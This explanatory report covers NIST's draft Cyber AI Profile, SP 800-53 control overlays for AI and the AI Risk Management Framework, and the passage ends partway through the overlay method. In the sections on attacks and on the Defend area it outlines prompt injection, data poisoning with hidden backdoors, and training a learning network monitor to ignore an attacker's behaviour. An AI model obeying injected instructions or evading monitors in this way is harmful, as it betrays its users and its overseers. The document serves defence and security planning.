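# Cybersecurity Framework profiles and security control overlays for AI systems

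## What are framework profiles, control overlays and AI RMF profiles?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It develops encryption standards and writes guidance on cybersecurity and AI. NIST is not a regulator, and most of its guidance is voluntary, although laws and contracts require some organisations, especially federal agencies, to follow parts of it.

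Since 2025 NIST has been adapting two of its security publications to AI. The Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a list of results that a security programme should achieve. The AI overlays apply SP 800-53, a catalogue of specific safeguards. Neither project had produced a final document by late 2026. Both sit beside the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in 2023 and which has its own profiles. The AI RMF covers AI risks of every kind, including discrimination and physical danger as well as hacking. An organisation following NIST on AI therefore has three sets of documents to read. Whether they form a single approach to governing AI or separate security and trustworthiness tracks depends a good deal on how each set works.

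### The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles

NIST wrote the first version of the CSF, in 2014, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The current version, CSF 2.0, is for organisations of any size and sector. In it NIST (2024) sorts cybersecurity outcomes under six functions:

- Govern: the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk.
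- Identify: it understands its current risks, which means knowing its assets and suppliers.
- Protect: it uses safeguards to manage those risks.
- Detect: it finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: it acts on an incident it has detected.
- Recover: it restores the assets and operations that the incident affected.

NIST draws the six Functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre, because decisions made there shape the other five. It advises organisations to work on all six at once rather than in stages.

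The functions contain 22 Categories, which contain 106 Subcategories, each with a code. For instance, PR.AA-05 covers access permissions and is the fifth Subcategory in the identity management, authentication and access control Category (AA) of the Protect function (PR).

Each Subcategory describes an outcome but not how to achieve it. NIST states that the outcomes are not a checklist of actions, and that the actions and the people responsible for them will vary by organisation. A bank might achieve PR.AA-05 with a dedicated identity-management system, while a charity with ten employees might do so by reviewing a list of accounts every few months. NIST publishes online references that link each outcome to more detailed guidance on how to achieve it, including SP 800-53.

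The CSF does not list its 106 outcomes in order of importance, so organisations use CSF profiles to decide which come first. An organisation can write a Current Profile, which records the outcomes it achieves and how well, and a Target Profile, which records the outcomes it wants to achieve. It can then plan its work around the gap between them. Both are Organizational Profiles, which are specific to the organisation that wrote them. A Community Profile is published for many organisations to share, usually because they work in the same sector, use the same technology or face the same type of threat. An organisation can use it as the starting point for its own Target Profile.

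The Cyber AI Profile is a Community Profile for a technology. NIST wrote in 2024 that the outcomes in CSF 2.0 cover all information and communications technology, including AI systems. But CSF 2.0 did not specify which outcomes AI makes more urgent, or what achieving them involves for a language model. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025, keeps the CSF's outcomes and adds proposed priorities and AI-specific considerations to them. It does not cover considerations beyond cybersecurity.

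### SP 800-53, its baselines and its overlays

SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision (2020), is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a specific safeguard, and the catalogue groups controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and CM for configuration management. AC-06 is Least Privilege, the rule that users and programs get only the access their tasks require. A control enhancement, numbered in parentheses, strengthens a control or adds to it. SI-07 covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, and its enhancement SI-07(01) adds integrity checks. Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls parameters. For example, one enhancement of AC-06 requires a periodic review of users' privileges and lets the organisation set how often.

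No system needs the whole catalogue. For a federal system, the choice of controls begins with three properties that information security has traditionally tried to preserve:

- Confidentiality: only people and programs with authorisation can see the information.
- Integrity: nobody changes or destroys the information improperly.
- Availability: authorised users can get at the information, and use it, when they need it.

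Under FIPS 199, a 2004 federal standard, an agency estimates how much harm the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability would each do. The impact is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. For example, an agency might run an AI assistant that summarises case files. A leak or corrupted summaries would each do serious harm (moderate), and a day's outage would do limited harm (low), so the system is rated moderate-impact.

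Each overall rating has a matching baseline, a starting set of controls that NIST lists in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. Higher impact levels have larger baselines. AC-06 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so the agency in the example would start with it, while an agency with a low-impact system would have to add it.

FIPS 199 counts harm, including harm to individuals, only when it follows from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the assistant summarises some people's files less accurately than others' because of how its developer trained it, and nobody has tampered with anything, the rating may not reflect that at all.

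A baseline is meant to be adjusted, and NIST calls this adjustment tailoring. In their presentation *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), the two NIST staff who introduced the overlay project, list four ways to tailor a control. An organisation can narrow where the control applies, substitute a compensating control, assign values to its parameters, or add detail about implementation.

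An overlay is a tailoring of security controls published for others to reuse. It can be a complete set of controls or a smaller set for one need, and it can add controls to a baseline, change them or remove them. Any community with a shared problem may write one. NIST's AI overlays will cover the work of AI developers and several kinds of AI use, including language-model assistants and AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text). The project assumes, as Pillitteri and Vassilev state, that the controls an AI system needs will largely resemble those that any software needs.

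NIST uses "baseline" in two senses. It defines a Community Profile as "a baseline of CSF outcomes", meaning a set of results with priorities, while an SP 800-53 baseline is a set of safeguards for a system at a given impact level. From here on, "baseline" means the SP 800-53 kind.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

A security framework mostly covers what might go wrong with an organisation's systems and information. The AI RMF starts from what an AI system might do to people, organisations and society, whether or not anyone attacks it. Like the CSF, it is voluntary and divides its functions into categories and subcategories.

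The AI RMF has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets up the policies, responsibilities and culture for managing AI risk. Under Map, it establishes the context: what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them. The CSF also has a Govern function, but it concerns cybersecurity risk, and a company could carry it out thoroughly without asking whether a model treats people fairly.

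The AI RMF also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

1. valid and reliable
2. safe
3. secure and resilient
4. accountable and transparent
5. explainable and interpretable
6. privacy-enhanced
7. fair, with harmful bias managed

Security is thus one of seven items, and NIST acknowledges that they can conflict. For example, making a model easier to interpret may reveal more about the people in its training data. Megas and colleagues note that the AI RMF refers readers to the CSF and to NIST's older Risk Management Framework for managing cybersecurity risks. The older framework, which is not an earlier edition of the AI RMF, is the process federal agencies use to select, implement and assess SP 800-53 controls.

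An AI RMF profile adapts the framework to one technology, sector or use. The best-known is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confabulation (confident false statements), harmful bias and weaknesses in information security. It lists about 200 suggested actions and links each to an AI RMF subcategory and to one or more of the risks.

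"Profile" means different things in the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI RMF. The Cyber AI Profile proposes an order of importance for the Cybersecurity Framework's existing outcomes. The Generative AI Profile adds risks and actions that the AI RMF itself does not spell out, and does not rank them.

### One safeguard in three forms

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search their email and shared files and send messages for them. If an outsider tricks the assistant, the damage depends on what it can access, so the company wants to limit that access. All three sets of documents are relevant to this problem.

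The relevant CSF outcome is PR.AA-05. An organisation achieves it by defining in a policy who and what may have access, enforcing and reviewing those permissions, and making sure they reflect least privilege and separation of duties (splitting a sensitive task so that no single person or program controls all of it). The wording does not mention AI. In their draft, Megas and colleagues add that organisations should treat AI systems separately from other entities on a network, with their own permissions and policies, and should give AI agents only the permissions their role requires. They explain that AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways.

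They also propose priorities, on a scale where 1 is the highest. PR.AA-05 gets a 1 for securing an organisation's own AI systems and for withstanding attacks that use AI, and a 2 for using AI in cyber defence. A security manager can see from these priorities that the outcome deserves early attention, but not which mailboxes the assistant may open or who should check. For that, the draft refers to twelve SP 800-53 controls, including AC-06.

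AC-06 is an instruction: allow users, and processes acting on behalf of users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An assistant that searches email for an employee is such a process, so the control applies to it as it stands. An overlay could make it more definite. It might require a monthly review of the assistant's privileges where SP 800-53 leaves the interval blank, or specify that the assistant may read a shared folder but not write to it. (Both are illustrations; NIST has not published these values.)

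The same control can also limit who has access to the model. Pillitteri and Vassilev give the example of model poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model to make it misbehave, perform worse or carry a hidden backdoor. AC-06 comes first in their list of eleven controls and enhancements that could manage this risk. It presumably helps because fewer people with access to the model means fewer who could corrupt it. An overlay for AI has to use this one control to cover both access to the model and, as with the email assistant, what the model itself can access.

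The AI RMF has no subcategory on access permissions. The nearest is Measure 2.7, under which an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of an AI system. The Generative AI Profile adds suggested actions to Measure 2.7, including one to apply established security measures and assess the likelihood and severity of threats such as data breaches, backdoors and model theft. This is much less specific than AC-06, and a company using only the AI RMF could easily miss the point about mailboxes.

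The AI RMF adds the question of whether the access is acceptable in the first place. Suppose a manager has permission to open a folder containing sick notes, and asks the assistant which members of the team are most often ill. Nobody has exceeded their permissions, and an assessor checking AC-06 might find everything in order. Under the AI RMF, the company should have considered that use when it mapped the system's context, and should have examined the privacy risk under Measure 2.10. SP 800-53 also has privacy controls that are relevant to such cases, but least privilege alone limits access to what a task requires, without addressing whether the task is appropriate.

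### The attacks

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and of defences against them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), which both security projects draw on. Five of the attacks matter most for comparing the documents:

- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a developer uses to train a model, so that the model learns to make errors or to respond to a hidden trigger.
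- In evasion, an attacker alters an input to a finished model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.
- In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its internal details or to build a copy.
- In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its legitimate instructions.

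Prompt injection is indirect when the model reads the injected text in a source such as a web page or an email while doing a task, rather than in the attacker's own conversation with it. The email assistant is exposed to indirect prompt injection because anyone can email its users.

Most of these attacks fit easily into the traditional security properties. Poisoning and evasion are attacks on integrity, and model extraction and membership inference are attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is harder to classify because its effect depends on the model's access. A model that can read files may leak them, a model that can edit files may corrupt them, and a model that can do neither may only produce an odd reply. Least privilege comes up often in guidance on AI agents because it limits the damage even when nobody can reliably prevent the injection.

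### Why the names changed in 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) pointed out that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier publications keep their wording unless amended separately.

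The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Readers who assume that meaning will badly misjudge what a federal page on "SI systems" covers.

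The vocabulary may shift again. According to Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Dickey warned that, in the meantime, organisations will see "SI" in federal material while state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to keep using "AI".

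NIST renamed both of its security projects. The overlay project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). A notice of October 20, 2026 on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* attributes the change to the order. The other project's page is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, but the draft it links to is still called the Cyber AI Profile because NIST did not rename documents it had already issued. NIST now also lists its April and May 2026 working sessions as sessions on the Cyber SI Profile, though they took place months before the order. Anyone tracing the history of either project has to search under both names.

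The change also created a clash inside SP 800-53, where "SI" was already the code for a control family, System and Information Integrity. That family includes SI-04 (System Monitoring) and SI-10 (Information Input Validation), which both apply to ordinary software as much as to AI. The overlap is hard to avoid in practice because the family matters a great deal for AI security, and five of the eleven entries in Pillitteri and Vassilev's list against model poisoning come from it. "SI" followed by a number is a control from the catalogue, while "SI" before a word like "system", "agent" or "developer" is the federal government's new name for AI.

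## What does NIST's Cyber AI Profile tell an organisation to do?

The Cyber AI Profile covers all 106 outcomes of the CSF. For each outcome, it suggests how soon to work on it and describes what AI changes, if NIST found any changes. The advice is voluntary, and much of it is to continue existing practices.

### From concept paper to draft

NIST proposed the Profile in a concept paper in February 2025. *NCCoE Cybersecurity and AI Workshop*, the invitation to a public workshop that April, listed three sources of risk for the Profile to cover: the cybersecurity of AI systems, cyberattacks that use AI, and cyber defence that uses AI. NIST discussed all three at the workshop, then held a working session on each in August and September. By December, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest, the outside group that NIST consults on it.

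NIST published the preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. Two of its nine authors work at NIST, and the other seven worked on it at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. NIST held a second workshop on January 14, 2026, closed the comment period on January 30, and received more than 1,400 comments. In the spring, NIST (2026) held three online working sessions, each limited to 500 people. The April 28 session covered the draft's priorities and wording. The May 5 session covered additional technical material on AI agents and on zero trust, a security approach that doesn't automatically trust users or devices because they are inside the network. The May 12 session covered the draft's format.

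The December 2025 text of the Profile is a preliminary draft, which warns that significant changes are possible. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026, but after renaming the project that autumn, it still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Anyone using the Profile then was still working from the preliminary draft.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The three sources of risk became three Focus Areas, each with a one-word name.

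Under **Secure**, an organisation has to protect AI systems, the data and machine-learning infrastructure in their supply chains, and the other systems they rely on. Megas and colleagues include ordinary uses such as a restaurant's demand forecasts and an insurer's premium calculations. They explain that the behaviour and weaknesses of AI systems depend more on context than those of other computer systems, and are harder to predict, diagnose and document. Some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data, so they are hard to fix even once found.

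**Defend** covers how a security team can use AI to sort through alerts, suggest how to contain an attack or draft the incident report. It also covers the risks of these tools. In one example from the draft, a model watches a network for malicious activity and keeps learning from the activity it monitors. An attacker could repeatedly set off its alarm without disrupting the network, until the model learns to treat that behaviour as a false alarm. The attacker could then use the same behaviour in a real attack without alerting anyone. The draft suggests stopping the model from learning from live activity or checking the data it learns from.

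The **Thwart** area covers attacks that use AI. Megas and colleagues mention phishing with faked audio and video, new forms of malware that evade signature-based detection, and AI agents that carry out successive attack phases. They think these attacks differ from others in their speed and scale, how easily people can launch them, and how they adapt. An organisation that uses no AI still has to deal with this area.

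### How to read a row

The Profile has six tables, one for each CSF function, and each row covers one Subcategory. A row contains:

- **General considerations**, which apply to more than one Focus Area, with a list of related SP 800-53 controls.
- **A proposed priority** of 1, 2 or 3 for each Focus Area.
- **Sample considerations** for each Focus Area. Defend may also have sample opportunities, meaning ways in which AI could help to achieve the outcome.
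- **Informative references**, which are laws, standards, guidelines and research papers that an organisation might consult.

The Profile takes its SP 800-53 controls directly from NIST's existing crosswalk between the CSF and that catalogue. The twelve controls listed beside PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions, are therefore the ones NIST lists for systems of any kind. NIST uses the overlays to choose and adapt controls for AI.

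The priorities are "High" (1), "Moderate" (2) and "Foundational" (3). The numbers do not measure difficulty. High-priority outcomes are the most critical for a Focus Area, and an organisation should typically address them first. Foundational outcomes are generally important but may be less urgent, and Megas and colleagues stress that this does not mean low priority. They call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both, and expect organisations to change them.

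Many cells contain the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This means that NIST found nothing specific to AI for that outcome and Focus Area, and that the organisation's existing security practices are sufficient. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for the April session, gives the example that encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is no different from encrypting other stored data.

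The priority is about how much an outcome matters, and the phrase is about whether AI changes the way to achieve it, so the phrase can appear beside a priority of 1. One example is GV.SC-07 in the Secure column, on monitoring the risks from suppliers. The Cyber AI Profile treats these risks as extremely important for AI, but the way to handle them as largely the same as for other software.

### Four rows in detail

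| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR.AA-05: access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ID.AM-07: inventories of data and metadata | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ID.RA-07: managing changes and exceptions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RC.RP-01: carrying out the recovery plan | 2 | 2 | 2 |

**Access permissions (PR.AA-05).** The company with the email assistant has different work to do for each of the two 1s in this row. Under Secure, it gives the assistant its own permissions and policies. Under Thwart, it needs the standard, robust access control that it should have anyway, because attackers can use AI to guess or steal credentials on a large scale. Under Defend, the Cyber AI Profile suggests periodically reviewing the privileges of defensive AI agents, as with other privileged accounts. It adds that AI can spot misuse of credentials by flagging unusual logins.

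**Data inventories (ID.AM-07).** Suppose the company trains the assistant further on its old customer emails. An ordinary inventory might record where the email archive is and who owns it. Under Secure, the Cyber AI Profile recommends also recording where the data came from, what consent or usage agreements apply to it, and how the developers altered it during training. Provenance matters for security because an unexplained modification could be a sign of data poisoning, and data from outside the organisation adds uncertainty.

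The outcome also gets a 1 under Defend, but for a different reason. The security team needs to know where its data is and what protection it requires, and AI can help find, label and classify that data. The outcome gets a 3 under Thwart, with the standard phrase.

**Managing changes (ID.RA-07).** With most software, a developer can reasonably predict what a small change will do. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may bring risks that nobody can know in advance. Developers may have to change a model and test it to find out what the change does. Megas and colleagues therefore recommend version control for training data and configuration values as well as for software and hardware.

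In this row, the warning about unpredictable changes is in the Secure column, which has a priority of 2. Defend and Thwart both have a 1, although standard practices apply to both. The explanation for Defend is that cyber defences play a critical role in protecting the organisation. These priorities are consistent with their intended meaning, but a manager who looks for the 1s to find out where AI requires something new will be misled.

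According to the Cyber AI Profile's row on recovery (RC.RP-01), how hard it is to recover from an incident depends on the attack, the model and the severity. In the simplest cases the organisation restores data from a backup, updates some software or changes credentials. In harder cases it returns to an older version of the system, and in the hardest it has to retrain the model completely. Returning to an older version may not be enough, because earlier versions may have the same weakness (PR.IR-03). The organisation then needs a new model that resists the attack, which can take substantial work to build and deploy.

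Under Defend, the Cyber AI Profile suggests checking that AI defences are reliable again before using them, and using AI to work out which systems to restore first. Under Thwart, it lists patches, new passwords and updated anti-virus or firewall protection, which were already standard advice before AI-enabled attacks.

### What the priorities add up to

NIST publishes no totals, so the following counts are this report's own, taken row by row from the tables. Each cell gives the number of 1s, 2s and 3s, in that order.

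| Function | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern (31 rows) | 6 / 10 / 15 | 8 / 13 / 10 | 3 / 10 / 18 |
| Identify (21) | 6 / 7 / 8 | 5 / 7 / 9 | 6 / 9 / 6 |
| Protect (22) | 7 / 7 / 8 | 7 / 11 / 4 | 9 / 8 / 5 |
| Detect (11) | 2 / 3 / 6 | 4 / 5 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 1 |
| Respond (13) | 2 / 4 / 7 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 7 / 3 |
| Recover (8) | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| All (106) | 23 / 33 / 50 | 28 / 43 / 35 | 24 / 44 / 38 |

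Within the Govern function, the figures for Thwart are the most lopsided. Only three of the 31 outcomes get a 1: setting the organisation's risk tolerance, allocating enough resources, and including cybersecurity in hiring and staffing. Standard practices apply to 22 of the 31. This implies that an organisation facing attackers who use AI can govern its security much as it did before, though it may have to accept different risks and pay for more staff and training. Most of what the Cyber AI Profile treats as urgent under Thwart is in Protect and Identify.

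In the Secure focus area, six outcomes under the Govern function are rated 1, the highest priority. Two concern suppliers. The other four are about knowing which services depend on AI, telling people about its limits, making sure staff understand those limits, and updating policies often enough. Standard practices apply to 18 of the 31 Govern outcomes.

Defend has the most 1s in Govern, and standard practices apply to only seven outcomes. One likely reason is that a defensive AI system may act without waiting for a person, for example by blocking traffic, so somebody has to authorise that in advance and answer for it. Under GV.RR-02, on roles and responsibilities, the Cyber AI Profile gives Defend a 1 and tells organisations to assign responsibility for automated defensive actions. Secure gets a 3 in the same row, although the advice there is to decide who is accountable for the actions of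 autonomous systems. The profile does not explain the difference, and it is hard to see why accountability should be urgent for an agent that blocks network traffic but less so for one that sends email to customers.

Across all six tables, 48 of the 106 outcomes have a priority of 1 in at least one Focus Area. An organisation that took on all three areas and started with the 1s would be starting with nearly half of the CSF's outcomes. Six outcomes have a 1 in every area: identifying vulnerabilities, identifying threats, estimating their likelihood and impact, training staff, keeping logs, and finding the root cause of an incident.

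### Putting the Profile to use

An appendix to the draft lists ways to use the Profile. They are not a numbered procedure, but a company could reasonably take them in this order:

1. **Choose the Focus Areas.** An organisation can take one area at a time, leave one out or add its own. The company with the email assistant might begin with Secure.
2. **Record what it does now.** It compares its practices with the considerations in each row and writes the result into its Current Profile. It might find, for instance, that nobody has recorded which emails the assistant's developers used for training.
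3. **Decide what it wants to achieve.** It uses the proposed priorities as a starting point for its Target Profile and changes those that do not suit it. Since the assistant writes to customers, the company might raise accountability for its actions from 3 to 1.
4. **Plan the work.** The gap between the two profiles helps it to assign money and staff, decide which outcomes to test, and write an action plan. It can limit itself to the 1s at first, which under Secure means 23 outcomes.
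5. **Tell suppliers what it expects.** Under GV.SC-06, for example, the authors suggest looking at how open a supplier is about its data, and at its training and evaluation methods, before signing a contract.

This guidance assumes that an organisation already has a security programme, as Megas and colleagues acknowledge. A large bank that reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply" can tell which of its practices are meant, but a small charity may have no such practices and would have to develop them first.

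### What participants and commenters wanted changed

People at the January workshop generally supported the project, according to NIST. They wanted more examples involving AI agents, use cases such as the security of industrial equipment, a workbook they could filter, and a version software could read. They also wanted help applying the advice, especially for smaller organisations, but asked NIST not to be too specific because detailed advice would soon be out of date.

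These requests conflict. An example that shows a small firm what to do with this year's email assistant may well be obsolete in two years. NIST can reduce some of the conflict by leaving the technical detail to the overlays, but then a small firm has to work through two documents. Participants also said that how to manage accountability for AI security remained an open question. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists governance and the Profile's stability over time among the main themes of the day.

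The written comments led NIST to reconsider two basic features of the draft, the priorities and the standard phrase. NIST has summarised the comments by theme without saying how many people raised each one, so it is hard to tell how common any particular view was.

#### The priorities

Commenters found the priorities unclear. Some wanted different names for the levels, and some wanted a fourth level. Others asked what it means when one outcome has different priorities in different Focus Areas, or how NIST had assigned them.

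The draft explains how it set priorities only by appealing to field observations and expert judgement, and the tables suggest that the priorities don't follow a single rule. PR.DS-11, on backups, has the same consideration word for word under Secure and Defend, which is to keep protected, tested copies of models, training data and configuration files. Its priority is 2 under Secure but 3 under Defend.

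The priority for RC.RP-02, on choosing and carrying out recovery actions, is also puzzling. It is the only 1 in the Recover table and appears under Defend, although standard practices apply. The row gives no reason for the 1, but it lists an opportunity to use AI to work out which systems to restore first. The priority may therefore reflect how useful AI could be rather than how much risk there is. NIST concedes in its essay that, in general, readers cannot tell whether the Defend priorities reflect considerations, opportunities or both.

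NIST put forward four options for the April session:

- keep the three levels, define them better and apply them consistently;
- add a fourth level for work that has to come first;
- replace the priorities with a scale showing how far AI differs from traditional cybersecurity for each outcome;
- drop the priorities altogether.

NIST preferred to drop the priorities. It argues mainly that the Profile's audience is too wide for one ranking to suit everyone, since a hospital, a shop and a power company have different priorities. An organisation may also already use another Community Profile with its own ranking, and would have to reconcile the two. NIST adds that priorities would become outdated quickly, and that a security manager might struggle to get money for an outcome given a priority of 3, even if it was critical for that organisation. Priorities are an optional part of a Community Profile,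 and NIST points out that its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services have none.

These are good reasons for caution about any single ranking, but dropping the priorities would remove much of what the draft was meant to provide. Megas and colleagues describe the Profile in its opening summary as offering "prioritized cybersecurity guidelines", and one of its stated purposes is to help organisations decide which outcomes to address sooner. An organisation with plenty of security staff can decide that from the considerations alone, but a small firm that asked for practical help would have 106 rows and no suggestion about where to start.

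The option of showing how far AI changes each outcome deserved more attention in the essay. These ratings would be the same for a hospital and a shop, so they would avoid NIST's main objection to priorities. They would also correct the misleading impression that ID.RA-07 gives, because Secure would presumably get the highest rating in that row. They would still go out of date as AI developed, and people would have to judge each outcome, so NIST would need to publish a method for these judgements too.

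#### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Some commenters thought this phrase ambiguous because organisations differ on what is standard, and in regulated industries standard practice may include legal requirements. Others made the more serious objection that language models bring risks, such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights, that go beyond standard controls, and that the phrase could hide these risks. One suggestion was to agree minimum standards for things such as monitoring data, AI agents' privileges, and the tests a system must pass after recovery.

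NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This resolves the ambiguity, since nobody has to decide what counts as standard. It does less to address the more serious objection, because under NIST's preferred definition the phrase would still mean that an organisation's existing programme is sufficient for AI systems, within the context of acceptable risk. Identifying no special considerations does not establish that existing practices are sufficient, particularly when NIST has not finished reviewing the literature.

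NIST had also drafted an alternative definition without this claim. It was a reminder to organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, the systems connected to them, and the channels through which they produce output or take action. That would have been useful to the company with the email assistant, because its existing safeguards may cover the mail server but not what the assistant does there.

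Both preferences were proposals for discussion. The wording matters more if NIST drops the priorities, because the phrase would then be the quickest way to see which rows to skip.

### Length, references, scope and definitions

The draft invites some other criticisms, and NIST has an answer to most of them.

The profile has 98 numbered pages, and 72 of them are tables. Some of the length is repetition. For example, six rows contain versions of the same sentence about AI spotting anomalies and unusual patterns faster than other tools. NIST says it used static tables to fit everything in one place on standard-size pages, and it asked reviewers to suggest better formats. A workbook that readers could filter would solve most of this problem. The company could filter for priority 1 under Secure and get 23 rows that show only that Focus Area.

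The references are incomplete in places. For Thwart, 18 of the 21 rows in Respond and Recover list no references, only a note that they are pending. NIST says its literature review is still in progress and asked commenters for suggestions, which is reasonable for a preliminary draft.

Some of the references already in the profile may not suit their rows. In the Secure column of the Govern table, 29 of the 31 rows cite the same entry on supply-chain risks, from a top-ten list of risks for language-model applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The entry is clearly relevant to the ten rows about suppliers. It is much less clear how the entry helps an organisation to understand its own mission, which is the outcome in the first row. Adding more references will not help much unless NIST also checks that each one suits its row.

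NIST deliberately put three purposes in one document. Barbara Cuthill, one of the draft's authors, said in NIST's announcement that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three". The areas also depend on each other, since a defensive AI system must itself be secured. Still, the arrangement does not always work for a reader interested in only one area. DE.CM-01, on monitoring networks, has a 1 under Thwart, but the text there is only the standard phrase and a reference to Defend, where most of the advice is about using AI for monitoring. An organisation that wants protection from AI-enabled attacks but does not plan to buy AI tools gets very little from that row. NIST asked reviewers whether to present the areas separately.

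The Cyber AI Profile deliberately does not define AI. Megas and colleagues explain that the term has many meanings and that the field is changing fast, so they leave the Profile open to the broadest sense. Their examples include language models and AI agents, but also search engines, scheduling systems and expert systems that follow rules written by people. This broad scope is useful because an organisation cannot avoid the advice by arguing that its product is not really AI.

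Some of the Profile's advice does not fit every system in scope. For example, the general considerations for GV.OC-05 say that "AI output is unpredictable", which is true of many language models but not of a scheduling program that gives the same answer every time. The Profile says that it highlights considerations unique to particular types of AI, and some rows do, such as where it covers the risk of language models running code. Elsewhere the reader has to work out which systems a remark is about. Participants in the January workshop thought that the Profile was on track to provide a consistent set of terms for AI, although the glossary in the draft they were discussing was an empty appendix that NIST intended to fill in later.

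## How are SP 800-53 security controls adapted to AI systems?

The Cyber AI Profile lists SP 800-53 controls without adapting them to AI. NIST is adapting them in its other project, the AI overlays. By early December 2026 it had published only a sample, an annotated outline from January 2026 with 11 draft entries for predictive AI. In these entries NIST selects controls that could help against attacks on AI and explains how to apply them to models and training data. It fills in one blank in the requirements and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

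### Origin, volumes and schedule

The overlays grew out of the first workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, in April 2025. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, feedback there led the agency to plan guidelines focused on implementation. NIST (2025) released a concept paper on August 14, 2025, proposing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The agency also opened a Slack channel where anyone interested could discuss the work with its staff.

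In the annotated outline, NIST (2026) proposed five reports:

- **NISTIR 8605:** an overview and the method
- **NISTIR 8605A:** using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- **NISTIR 8605B:** adapting and using generative AI
- **NISTIR 8605C:** controls for AI developers
- **NISTIR 8605D:** using AI agents, singly or in groups

NIST started with predictive AI, which analyses past data to forecast events or classify things. Examples in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* include recommendation services and credit underwriting.

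The schedule has slipped more than once. In August 2025, Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned to release the first draft in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). NIST later said it was aiming for early in that fiscal year. In the January outline, it planned to release drafts of 8605 and 8605A by the third quarter (April to June 2026) and final versions of all five reports in 2027, if resources allowed. Slides in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) show that its staff were still drafting both reports on May 5.

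That month Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the overlays, told a conference that she expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the agent overlay by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). On December 2, 2026, the latest overlay text on NIST's project page was still the January outline. Pillitteri had said that NIST would issue the drafts in sequence to apply the lessons of each to the next, so a delay to the first draft probably delays the others.

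### From an attack to a control

Pillitteri and Vassilev presented a four-step method in 2025: choose a use case, assess its security risks, select and tailor controls for those risks, and look for gaps in the organisation's existing controls.

NIST's two use cases for predictive AI are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a company analyses sensor data from its machines to predict failures, creates work orders automatically, and then updates the model based on the maintenance the machines actually needed. For both use cases, NIST considers models hosted on the organisation's premises and models hosted by a third party.

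NIST then builds the overlay in three stages:

1. **Map attacks to controls.** NIST takes its list of attacks from the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which gives each attack a number. For example, data poisoning is NISTAML.013. An attacker might send the maintenance model false sensor readings until it learns to ignore the signs of a failing pump. NIST looks for SP 800-53 controls that could prevent this or limit the damage.
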